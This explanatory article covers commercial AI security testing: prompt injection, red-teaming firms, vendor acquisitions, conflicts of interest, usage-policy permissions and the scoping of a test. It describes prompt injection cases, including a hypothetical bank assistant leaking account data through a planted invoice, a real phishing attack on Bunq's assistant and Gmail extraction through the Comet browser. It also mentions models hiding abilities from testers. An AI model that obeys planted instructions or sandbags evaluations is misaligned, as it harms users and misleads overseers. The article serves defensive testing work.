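# Commercial AI security testing firms and vulnerability disclosure

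## What AI security testing is and who takes part

AI security testing means attacking an AI system, with permission, to learn what a hostile person could make it do. Companies that build or use such systems often pay outside firms to test them and report the weaknesses they find. The practice grew out of two older ones. In penetration testing, hired specialists try to break into a client's computers within agreed limits. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a weakness first tells the maker privately, then publishes after the maker fixes it or an agreed date passes.

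In a hypothetical case, a bank adds a customer-service assistant to its app. Customers can ask it about their payments and upload documents, such as invoices, for it to read. The bank bought the assistant from a software company, which rents a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which produces text by predicting what comes next) from an AI developer. Before the launch, the bank hires a security firm to attack the assistant for two weeks. On the fourth day, the testers find that instructions planted in a document can make the assistant disclose the customer's account data to the document's author. This is called prompt injection, an attack in which text in an AI system's input makes the system follow the attacker's instructions.

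The bank is the client because it commissions and pays for the test. The security firm is the testing firm and the finder of this weakness. The term "finder" covers firms, lone researchers and any AI agents they run. A vendor is an organisation that makes the affected product and can fix it. The software company is the application vendor, and the AI developer is the model vendor. A coordinator is a neutral body, such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, that can pass the report between vendors if the same weakness turns up in several companies' products. The public, which includes the bank's customers and those of any other bank that bought the same assistant, also has a stake.

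The bank pays for the testing but can't fix much itself. It can stop the assistant from reading uploads or cut it off from account records, but either step removes a good part of what the bank paid for. The application vendor can do more, such as withdrawing access to account data whenever the assistant handles a stranger's document. Only the model vendor can retrain the model, and it has no contract with the testing firm. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort evaluators by their independence from a system's provider. First-party evaluators are in-house, second-party evaluators work under contract, and third-party evaluators have no contract. On that scale, the firm is a second party to the bank and a third party to the model vendor during the same two weeks. The model vendor's terms of service may even forbid some of the work. Longpre and Appel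 point out that a ban on "reverse engineering", read broadly, can cover ordinary research.

In August 2023, David C's *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* described a hypothetical bank assistant that reads a hostile payment reference and sends the customer's money to the attacker. David C is a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency. By April 2026 there was a similar real case. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) reported in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that a transfer of two euro cents could make the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, deliver a convincing phishing message. This account comes from the firm that did the testing, Blue41, which sells protection for AI agents. All major US banks now deploy AI agents, in payments among other areas, according to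 Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026).

### Vulnerability, flaw, hazard and incident

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys existing reporting channels and proposes a common form, defines four overlapping terms for what a tester might find. An incident is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The definition of a vulnerability has the same core wording, but safety engineers use the term "hazard", while security professionals use "vulnerability" when they discuss threats to software. A flaw, the broadest term, is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a written or unwritten policy on the safety, security or other ill effects of using the system. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before any harm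 has occurred.

The bank's assistant has a vulnerability, which is a kind of flaw. If someone uses it against a customer, that is an incident. If the assistant also misstates the overdraft fee to anyone who asks, that is a second flaw, which a safety engineer might call a hazard. A security tester would probably not list it as a vulnerability, because an attacker gains nothing from it.

Security people usually use a narrower definition than *FLARE-AI*. The CVE programme, the public catalogue that numbers software vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that many problems with AI models, such as bias, fall outside that definition. They too prefer "flaw", but they define it as unexpected behaviour outside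 the model's stated intent and scope. Unlike the test in *FLARE-AI*, theirs depends on what the vendor has written down, so a finder has little to measure a complaint against if the vendor's documentation is sparse. A test that counts breaches of unwritten policy avoids that problem, but the two sides can argue for a long time about whether a breach occurred.

### What each service promises the buyer

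The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for companies that handle card payments, compares vulnerability scans with penetration tests because the industry still confused the two. A vulnerability scan produces a ranked list of known weaknesses. Automated tools check the client's machines, taking seconds or minutes for each, and a person reviews the results. In a penetration test, testers try to get in by exploiting weaknesses and defeating the defences. They work largely by hand over days or weeks, and they report how far each weakness let them get.

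Neither service promises a complete list of vulnerabilities. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines a penetration test as a way to gain assurance in a system's security by trying to breach it with an adversary's tools and techniques. NCSC guidance quoted in Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, a page for software testers, compares the test to a financial audit, because the client's own staff should be finding vulnerabilities day to day and the outside testers check whether that process works. NCSC's CHECK page, though, also recommends penetration tests as a great way of finding vulnerabilities. If the firm had found nothing, the bank would have learned only that these testers did not get in with the access and two weeks they had.

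AI red teaming is the most loosely defined of these terms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as an interactive attempt to break an AI system, with practices that vary widely and few established standards. It often covers harmful behaviour, such as violent output, as well as security. The service a buyer gets therefore depends on the threat model, which describes the system, its relevant weaknesses and the situations in which they might arise. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to try to break into its vault. A team given lockpicks will test the locks, while a team given personnel files will test whether an employee can be talked into opening the door. If the bank equips the team for the wrong threat, it will have a false sense of security.

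Buyers face the same risk with AI. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, a buyer's guide from a non-profit security foundation, warns against "jailbreak-only" offers. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should refuse. A firm that tested the bank's assistant only for jailbreaks would have missed the leak, which exists because the assistant can reach account records. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) likewise treats red teaming as real-world attacks on whole systems, not just models. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* uses the term in its title for the security part of AI red teaming. It treats conventional penetration testing as separate, but recommends combining the two for AI agents, which can take actions with software tools.

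Published research on AI red teaming and traditional red teaming has overlapped surprisingly little. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on traditional red teaming. None of the traditional papers reported an attack on an AI component, and the AI papers did not report scanning, exploiting ordinary software, or agreeing terms before a test. Commercial work may well differ from what these papers describe.

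An audit checks a system against a list. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes guidelines for checking whether an AI application's controls are in place and effective, and an auditor can do much of this without breaking into anything. Cattell and colleagues argue that AI policy has relied too heavily on audits, which are periodic and provide no structured way to handle problems that users discover between them.

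A bug bounty is a vendor's standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws made under its rules. The vendor pays only for results, but it has no assurance that anybody competent will examine a particular feature. The rules may also exclude many kinds of problems. Longpre and Appel note that bounties covering AI systems often accept only security flaws.

### How AI systems differ from ordinary software

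Ordinary software mostly does the same thing with the same input, so a vendor can reproduce a reported fault, but a language model's output can change from one attempt to the next. Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured the effect with five hijacking tasks, which used hostile text to try to divert an AI agent from its job. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, gives an average attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) of 57% with one try and 80% with 25. The staff tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which has long been superseded, but the statistical point that repeated tries raise the chance of success does not depend on the model.

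If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 2% of the time therefore has about a 40% chance of working at least once in 25 tries. Low success rates also make fixes hard to confirm. If the planted document still works 2% of the time after a fix, there is about an 82% chance that it won't work in any of ten retests. This is why the OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to run each test several times and report a rate instead of a pass or a fail.

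Some errors are also expected. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. The vendor learns little from a report that one unwanted message got through, but can use a report that describes a repeatable method for getting past the filter.

The second difference is that language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. SQL is a language for querying databases, and in an SQL injection an attacker enters SQL where a program expects plain data, such as a name. A careless program pastes it into its own query, and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database never treats the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by David C in December 2025, explains why language models have no equivalent fix. The developer's instructions, the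 customer's question and the uploaded document all reach the model as a single run of text, and the model predicts the next piece of it. Developers can label the document as data, or train the model to give their own instructions priority. Both measures make a successful attack less likely, but neither creates a boundary, and David C thinks it quite possible that no measure will ever fully work.

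NIST describes hijacking as the latest version of an old problem, the lack of separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. David C agrees about the mechanism but considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because engineers who know SQL injection expect the same fix to work. On this view, it is better to assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and to use ordinary code to limit what the assistant can then do. One rule of thumb is that an assistant's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

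NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, and they succeeded against every model at least once. The bank can already assume that prompt injection is possible, so a useful report shows what an attacker can reach and how often.

The third difference is how faults are repaired. A programmer can often fix a conventional vulnerability with a small change to the code. Cattell and colleagues list retraining, changing the architecture and redefining the model's purpose as repairs for a fault in a model. Even then, the person who found the fault may struggle to verify the repair, since most vendors run their models on their own servers and users can't see which version they are getting. Some faults have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues point to adversarial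 examples, images altered so that a classifier misreads them, on which researchers have made little progress in more than a decade. A fault may also affect more than one vendor, since some attacks that worked on one company's model in the NIST contest also worked on another's.

Many faults in AI products are still quick to fix, however. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a weakness that the firm found in its own bank's chatbot and could trigger with a hostile PDF. The firm reported the problem on 13 July 2026. The bank acknowledged the report on the afternoon of 15 July and announced a fix less than two and a half hours later. The bank could act quickly because the fault was in its own web code, which displayed the chatbot's output unsafely. The chatbot is still susceptible to prompt injection, which the firm calls an unsolved problem.

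People disagree about how much these differences should change security testing. Sinha and colleagues treat AI red teaming as a branch of traditional security red teaming, and they note that ordinary computing has unpatchable faults too, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. Others want separate disclosure centres and bounties for AI, and fear that following security practices will impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues have the better case on finding faults. Attackers take the easiest way in, and the leak at the invented bank runs through a file upload, a model and a set of account permissions, so a team that understood only one of the three could easily miss it. Traditional security practices are harder to apply to repair, and Sinha and colleagues themselves say that unpatchable faults may need longer disclosure timelines and coordination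 among more parties.

### From penetration testing to language models

Red teaming began in military war games and later spread to computer security, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Paying for penetration tests was established practice by November 2004, when *Penetration testing*, a British briefing note from Jisc, reported that organisations increasingly commissioned tests to meet the standards for joining public-sector networks or processing payments. Cattell and colleagues trace disclosure practices back about 30 years, with the CVE catalogue appearing in 1999 and formal schemes for naming products, classifying weaknesses and scoring severity following in the mid-2000s.

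Machine learning entered this system late. The first CVE identifier for a problem caused by a machine-learning model has a 2019 number and concerns a product from the email security company Proofpoint. According to ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, Jon Cefalu made the first report of prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. When ChatGPT was released that November, few people in AI without a military or security background had heard of red teaming. Within a year, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, had hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to then, and OpenAI had opened a bug bounty for the infrastructure around its models. By January 2025, Microsoft had red-teamed more than 100 of its own generative AI products. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reported that CREST, a body that accredits security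 firms, launched an accreditation for testers of AI systems in August 2026 because buyers of outside tests still had no recognised way to tell which firms were competent.

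## The testing firms, their owners and their customers

The bank can buy its test by hiring consultants for two weeks, renting software that its own developers use to run the attacks, or offering money to any outsider who finds a way in. These options differ in who does the testing and why the seller might want a particular result. Ownership further complicates the sellers' incentives, because large security companies and one AI developer have bought many of the specialist start-ups since 2024.

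### Consultancies

Security consultancies sell the time of skilled people. Trail of Bits examines the whole process of building a client's AI system, including the software libraries, the hardware and the origin of the training data. It also measures how good a model is at hacking by comparing it with experts, other tools and novices who have AI help. AI is a smaller part of IBM's *X-Force Red Penetration Testing Services*, which also covers mainframes, networks and employees, whom the testers try to fool with phishing messages and calls. Kroll, a risk advisory firm, lets clients buy AI penetration tests through a retainer that also covers other security work and gives them priority with Kroll's investigators after a break-in.

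CrowdStrike, whose main business is software that protects computers and cloud systems, launched its AI red teaming service in November 2024. CrowdStrike's *AI Red Team Services* offers penetration tests of applications built on language models, simulated attacks tailored to the client, and exercises in which a red team attacks while a blue team defends. Charlotte AI, a CrowdStrike product, helps the blue team spot the attack.

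Consultancies usually base their fee on the number of tester days the job needs. None of these four advertises a rate, so a buyer has to describe the system and ask for a quote. Typical clients are companies like the bank, which have built something on another company's model, but AI companies buy this work too. Trail of Bits has published its assessment of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

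Most reports stay private, so consultancies need other ways to prove their skill. Trail of Bits gives away testing tools, offers a free hour with an engineer, and publishes discoveries such as LeftoverLocals, a weakness in graphics chips that let one program read data left behind by another. Kroll has published that it found prompt injection in 92% of its AI assessments and rated 80% of those vulnerabilities as high or medium risk. It doesn't say how many assessments it did, and companies that pay for a test may not be typical. The 92% figure is still believable, because contestants in the NIST competition beat every model they attacked. It probably reflects the weakness of language models more than Kroll's skill, since a less able firm might report a similar number.

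### Testing software

Testing software lets the client's own developers run the tests and repeat them whenever they change the application. Promptfoo is a popular example. Ian Webster started it on nights and weekends while he led language-model engineering at the chat company Discord, because conventional scanners could not deal with prompt injection or with a chatbot that promised users things it had no authority to give. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* explains that the software connects to the client's application through the chat window or a programming interface, and uses AI models to act as users or attackers. When an attack succeeds, the software records it, analyses why it worked and uses that analysis to refine the next attempt.

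Promptfoo has an open-core business model, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. The basic program is free and its code is public, while larger customers pay for a fuller version. In July 2025, Promptfoo counted more than 125,000 developers using the free program and just over 30 Fortune 500 companies using the paid one.

Published prices are rare here too. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares ten open-source tools with six commercial platforms, of which only Enkrypt AI has a public price list. Enkrypt AI offers a free plan, plans at $149 and $1,499 a month, and larger contracts by negotiation. The same comparison suggests some checks for buyers, including whether a tool can attack the real application or only the bare model, and whether it can hide instructions in documents and web pages, since the bank needs both abilities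 to find its leak.

Sellers prefer to advertise the number of attacks. CrowdStrike (2026) says that Dreadnode, a testing company it is buying, has more than 100 attack strategies, while the index gives 70-odd. Anaconda, a distributor of Python software that bought Enkrypt AI in August 2026, claims more than 300 attack categories, according to Help Net Security's *Anaconda combines agent swarms with autonomous security testing* (2026). These totals are almost useless for comparing products, because one company may count as a single category what another counts as a dozen strategies.

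Scan statistics are the other common form of advertising, and they need the same care. Enkrypt AI scans MCP servers, programs that give AI agents access to tools and data through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* reported that the company had scanned about 25,000 servers in two months and found vulnerabilities in 73% of them. By October, Anaconda gave the same totals for four months of scanning. Help Net Security's *Anaconda Vulnerability Remediation tests Python security fixes in customer environments* (2026) put the December figure at 48% of more than 64,000 servers. The later scan may have reached safer servers, or Enkrypt AI may have changed what it counts. Anaconda used the December figure to promote a free safety check, which allows a limited number of tests before the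 customer needs a subscription.

### Laboratories, bounty platforms and AI attackers

Specialist laboratories such as Irregular test models that AI developers have not yet released. Developers pay them to find out what a new model could do if misused and how well its safeguards hold. The laboratories need staff who understand both hacking and machine learning. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so the laboratories have a tiny market, and they negotiate fees with developers in private. They get publicity mainly when a developer names them in the safety report for a new model. Gray Swan has a broader business. It sells continuous testing and a separate product that protects systems in use, and it runs a public arena where outsiders compete to break models.

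HackerOne and Bugcrowd run bug bounties for other companies. Freelance testers send in reports, and the platform screens the reports and charges the client for running the programme. This gives the client access to far more people than a consultancy could send, but the freelancers go where they expect to be paid. They also care about their reputation, since a good public record can bring invitations to private programmes. Bugcrowd has also moved into software. It bought Mayhem Security, which makes AI-powered testing tools, in November 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2025).

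At start-ups such as Cathedral and Hacktron, AI agents do much of the attacking. A young company with few past clients has a lot to gain from announcing a vulnerability in a famous target. These start-ups also compete with AI developers. Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, which looks for vulnerabilities in software, in February 2026, and OpenAI widened access to a similar product, Codex Security, in March. A start-up may therefore be renting a model from a company that sells a rival product.

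### The acquisitions of 2024 to 2026

Buyers rarely disclose what they paid. In the table, a dagger marks a figure from *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, an article by the market research firm Forrester, and an asterisk marks a price reported by the *Wall Street Journal*. The dates show when the deals were announced.

| Target | Buyer | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | 26 August 2024 | Undisclosed; about $500m† (estimate) |
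| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | Undisclosed; $650m† |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | 2025 | About $250m† |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | 2025 | $180m† |
| Lakera | Check Point | 2025 | About $300m† |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | 16 September 2025 | Undisclosed; $260m* |
| SPLX | Zscaler | November 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 9 March 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | 4 August 2026 | No figure given |
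| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | 3 November 2026 | Undisclosed; $95m* |
| Pillar Security | Vanta | 9 November 2026 | No figure given |

Cisco announced that it planned to buy Robust Intelligence, in which it had already invested. Palo Alto Networks (2025) reported that it completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025. The Dreadnode deal had not closed when CrowdStrike announced it.

Many of the acquired firms in the table mainly sold defences rather than testing. Forrester describes Lakera's attraction as its guardrails, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs while it runs. CalypsoAI offered something similar, and SentinelOne wanted Prompt Security for monitoring how a company's staff use AI. CRN's *CrowdStrike To Expand AI Security Portfolio With Deal To Acquire Pangea* (2025) also describes Pangea as a seller of guardrails. Testing was the core business at SPLX, Promptfoo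 and Dreadnode. The buyers are combining testing with defences. Palo Alto Networks' platform, for example, now includes both red teaming and protection for systems in use, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI*.

Forrester thinks the buyers wanted scarce experts and a quick way into the market, and above all did not want to be the only large security company with nothing to offer on AI. The start-ups had reasons to sell early, including tight security budgets and the cost of meeting each country's rules. These deals are still a small share of the security industry's mergers and acquisitions. Kovacs, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, counts 426 in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies.

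CrowdStrike agreed in November 2026 to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares, according to Help Net Security's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9 billion* (2026). If shareholders and regulators approve, CrowdStrike will own SPLX, Dreadnode and its own red team. A bank that wanted a second opinion on a CrowdStrike test would then have one fewer outside firm to choose from.

Compliance companies, which help clients prove they meet security standards, are also buying testing firms. One of them, Vanta, plans to build Pillar's tools for testing and securing AI agents into its own product during 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026). Another, A-LIGN, bought the security testing firm Pathfynder in September 2026.

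### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, a platform companies use to create and run AI agents. Automated red teaming would become a standard part of Frontier, and OpenAI promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source project. Promptfoo had 23 employees. Kovacs gives its last reported valuation as $86 million, while Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) gives $119 million. Both cite the data company PitchBook but disagree, so neither figure is a reliable guide to the purchase price.

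OpenAI's acquisition of Promptfoo attracted attention because people use the tool to compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals. A company choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic can run the same attacks on both companies' models and see which resists them better. Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users.

An owner could tilt such a comparison without falsifying anything. It could aim new attacks mainly at the weak points of other companies' models, or be slow to fix the software's connections to those models. More subtly, it could influence the grading, since such software often uses a second language model to judge whether an attack worked, and many answers are borderline. TinyFish's *OpenAI Buys Promptfoo*, a newsletter article, says that Promptfoo's default red-team grader runs on GPT-5, an OpenAI model. If so, a client who keeps the default is using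 one competitor's model to grade another's answers. TinyFish also complains that OpenAI has announced no separation between the people who run the open-source project and those who build Frontier.

Promptfoo's founders answer that the tool will stay open source and keep supporting many providers (Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*). This is a fairly strong reply, because the MIT licence, which the project still uses, lets anyone read, copy and change the code. Engineers at a rival company can inspect the attacks and the grading instructions, and a suspicious user can switch to a different grader. If OpenAI spoiled the project, other people could continue from an earlier copy. TinyFish objects that code is easy to copy but that 248 contributors and a large base of corporate users are hard to move. That is true, and it would make a breakaway difficult, but still possible.

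OpenAI appears to have kept its promise so far. The Agent Security Index recorded a new release of Promptfoo on 25 October 2026 and further changes on 9 November, eight months after the announcement. Promptfoo still advertises side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In June, OpenAI (2026) began to wind down Evals, its own product for testing AI applications, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. Evals keeps a customer's tests on OpenAI's platform, while Promptfoo keeps them in a file that the customer can take elsewhere. The change makes it easier for customers to leave OpenAI, but it also brings more users to a tool that OpenAI controls.

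TinyFish gives no example of a skewed result. Outsiders could look for one quite cheaply by running the same attacks with graders from several companies and checking whether the ranking of the models changes. An open licence is less useful against neglect, because it can't require OpenAI to write the attacks that would make its own next model look worst, or to put its best new tests in the free program instead of Frontier.

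Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* expects the acquisition to hurt Promptfoo when companies choose which tool to buy. Companies that use several makers' models may prefer a tool that no model maker owns, however well Promptfoo works. The paper suggests Protect AI and SPLX among the neutral alternatives, but these belong to Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which sell AI defences, so the buyer would still face a conflict of interest. Free tools can have the same problem. NVIDIA makes garak, Microsoft makes PyRIT and Tencent makes AI-Infra-Guard, and all three companies have AI businesses. A buyer who wants to avoid AI companies could use Inspect, from the British government's AI Security Institute, or AgentDojo, a research benchmark from the university ETH Zurich.

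### How the source of the money can bend the findings

In an ordinary test, the client chooses the firm, sets the limits and decides who reads the report. This does little harm if the client wants to know the truth, because a firm that misses a leak will look incompetent when a criminal finds it. The danger is greater when the client wants a document to show a regulator or its own board. A narrow test with mild conclusions then suits the client better, and the firm wants to be hired again. Compliance companies that own testing firms have a similar incentive, since their customers usually come to them to pass.

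Software gives the client more direct control over the result. According to CrowdStrike's description of Dreadnode, operators can reclassify findings and change their severity, and the dashboard totals update automatically. Automated graders make mistakes, so someone has to be able to correct them, and the operators document their reasons. But a manager with a launch date to meet could use the same feature to make a bad result look acceptable.

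A tester that also sells the defence has the opposite temptation, to find many problems and make them sound alarming. Blue41, which tested Bunq's assistant, is in this position, so its recommended fix deserves a close look, though this is no reason to think its finding was false. CrowdStrike plans to turn Dreadnode's findings into suggested rules for its own protection product, Falcon Guardian. Clients may well like this, because it shortens the time between finding a problem and blocking it. But the best fix for a bank like Bunq might be to restrict the assistant's access to account data, which would earn CrowdStrike nothing. Anaconda now sells red teaming, guardrails and, since December, repairs to vulnerable Python packages, so it can profit at every stage. CrowdStrike also intends to use Dreadnode's testing data to improve its own security models, and clients might reasonably ask how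 much of that data will describe their weaknesses.

Laboratories that test unreleased models depend on very few customers. A laboratory with five equal customers would lose 20% of its income if one left, while a consultancy with 200 would lose half a percent. The developer also controls access to the model, so a laboratory that falls out with it loses the chance to do the work as well as the fee. This gives laboratories a reason to soften their results, though public evidence that one has done so to keep a customer is hard to find. There is also some pressure to test rigorously, because a developer that fears a disaster wants to hear about problems before release.

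Exaggeration is probably the easiest of these faults to catch, because if the bank doubts a finding, it can ask for the exact steps and have someone else repeat the attack. It is much harder to notice a test the firm decided not to run, or a line of attack it dropped when the client seemed unhappy. This suggests that dependence on a few powerful customers is a bigger worry than the sale of defences. The bank can hire one firm to test and another to make the repair, and it can ask for a record of every attack the testers tried, including those that failed. People who rely on a laboratory's verdict about a new model usually can't ask for any of this, because they are not parties to the contract.

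## How a paid test runs, from contract to report

Once the bank has chosen a firm, they have to agree on the targets, get permission from everyone who owns part of the assistant, and set limits on the attacks. The attacks then run for two weeks. Afterwards, the bank and the firm go through a draft report together, and the testers check whatever the bank and its suppliers have fixed.

### Scope and threat model

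Scoping begins when the bank tells the firm what parts the assistant has, which companies supply them, what data it can reach and how much the bank wants to spend. The result is a statement of work, the part of the contract that lists the targets, the goals and the number of tester days. Good goals are questions that a test can answer. When Meta hired Trail of Bits to review an AI feature in WhatsApp, one question was whether Meta's own engineers could use their privileged access to break the feature's privacy guarantees (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*). The bank might ask whether a stranger can get a customer's account data through a document the stranger wrote. If the bank lists only the chat window as a target, the testers won't upload an invoice and will miss the leak.

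The scope also determines what expertise the job needs. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) includes the make-up of the team among the main design decisions. The consultancy NCC Group used specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI to review the same WhatsApp feature.

The testers build the threat model by reading the design documents and questioning the engineers, then use it to decide where to spend their time. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a test that Perplexity commissioned before it launched Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant. Guided by a threat model, the testers showed that four prompt injection techniques could extract private information from a user's Gmail account.

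Some firms rely more on public lists. The consultancy KoreLogic tests against OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications and uses ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE. Trail of Bits criticises firms that follow a predefined checklist. A list stops testers from forgetting a common attack, but it won't include the bank's particular mix of file uploads and account permissions. The threat model should therefore take priority when time is short. But testers build it largely from the client's documents, which may describe the system as it was planned rather than as it runs.

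### Permission to attack someone else's model

In an ordinary penetration test, the client signs a document that authorises the firm to attack named systems between certain dates. Without it, the same work could be a crime. The bank can sign for its own app and account records, but not for the two vendors' products or for the servers of any other company that hosts the model. For those, the testers need each company's consent or published rules that already allow the work.

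Cloud companies place fairly few restrictions on testing systems that the customer runs itself. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* lets customers test their own infrastructure without prior approval if the service is on a published list, and Microsoft stopped requiring pre-approval for its Azure cloud in 2017. But hosted products can be off limits. AWS's *Load and penetration testing* bars customers from penetration testing Connect, its customer-service platform.

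Most of the big model providers are stricter:

- **Anthropic.** Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from bypassing guardrails, for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". It also binds companies that reach the Claude models through a cloud provider, and the end users of products built on Claude.
- **OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners.
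- **Google.** Google forbids its cloud customers to "test or reverse-engineer the Services in order to find limitations or vulnerabilities", unless their contract expressly permits it.
- **Microsoft.** Microsoft encourages attempts to break out of an AI system's boundaries, including "bypassing restrictions in the system prompt" (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Testers must stay within their own accounts, and they may not extract training data or model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

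A lawyer could argue either way about how far these bans apply to the bank's test. A hostile invoice mainly tests the limits that the application vendor set, not the model developer's safeguards. The bank solicited the test, but OpenAI didn't. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that a company can enforce its usage policy by closing accounts or taking legal action, so written consent is worth some delay. The application vendor is probably best placed to request it, since it holds the contract with the model vendor. OpenAI's disclosure policy explains how to request authorisation for security testing.

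One company's consent doesn't cover another's product. For instance, Microsoft sells access to Claude through its Foundry service and encourages testers, but that doesn't lift Anthropic's ban.

Automated monitoring can flag even an authorised test as abuse. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring*, Google staff may manually review a project that consistently shows suspicious activity. Anthropic may slow down or suspend an account it suspects. If the testers share an account with the live assistant, a suspension could cut off the bank's customers. A separate test account avoids this, but it needs the same settings as the live one.

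The testers may also need approval for their own tools. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) relaxes some of Claude's safeguards for approved security professionals, including penetration testers. The testing firm itself must apply, and it needs a further approval before it can use this access for clients. Anthropic aims to decide on penetration testing firms' applications within two weeks, but reviews are running late, and the approval for client work takes about another week. Together, the two approvals take longer than the bank's whole test. The usage policy still applies in full, so the programme does not permit attacks on Claude itself.

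If consent doesn't arrive in time, the firm may leave the model out of scope to stay on schedule. The report should then make this omission obvious, or the bank's board may assume the testers covered the whole assistant.

### Rules of engagement

The rules of engagement turn these permissions into daily instructions. They cover the permitted methods and hours, how testers must handle any data they reach, whom to call, and when to stop. The bank might supply accounts for invented customers, limit test payments to a few cents, and require the testers to phone before trying anything that could interrupt the service.

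Microsoft's published rules are an example of such a document. Once testers have initial proof that a weakness exists, they may not use it to explore further. They may not overload a service, send phishing messages to Microsoft's staff or use other people's passwords, even leaked ones. If they reach someone else's data by accident, they must stop, tell Microsoft and delete the data. These rules bind both the customer and any consultancy it hires.

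Tests of AI agents need some extra rules. An agent that can send email may pass a test attack on to a real person, so the testers should replace its outside contacts with dummies. They should also check for themselves that a supposedly isolated test environment has no route to the internet. Any traffic limits should allow repeated attempts.

### What different levels of access allow a tester to conclude

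The bank has to decide how much to show the testers. More access supports stronger conclusions, though not about everything.

| Access | What a tester can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface only | A given attack works on the product that customers use | Why an attack failed, and whether a small change would make it work |
| System prompts and logs | Which step failed, which tool the assistant called and what data it received | Faults in code that no test happened to trigger |
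| Source code, weights or safeguards switched off | Whether a route to the data exists in the code, or what the model can do without its protections | How easily an outsider would find the route, and whether the live product matches the version under review |

With only the public interface, the testers might see that the assistant did not follow a planted instruction but not know whether the model ignored it, a filter caught it or the document failed to load. The logs would usually show which of these happened. The source code would show whether the assistant can reach account data while it reads a stranger's document, which matters more than how it responds to any single planted instruction.

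If a model with its safeguards on fails to write attack code, testers can't tell whether it was unable or refused. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, for this reason, outside cybersecurity and biology testers tried models both with and without their safety measures. Some organisations could also read the models' written reasoning to look for signs that a model was hiding its abilities.

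For a short test, the bank should normally give testers the logs and design documents, and have them confirm their main findings from an ordinary customer's account. Some clients prefer to give testers only what a criminal would have, because this seems more realistic, but a criminal can take months and the bank is paying for two weeks. Testers without the system prompt or logs may spend several of those days working out things an engineer could have told them in an hour. The bank also has to arrange this access early, since testers who get their login on the third day have lost a fifth of a ten-day test.

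### From the first finding to the final report

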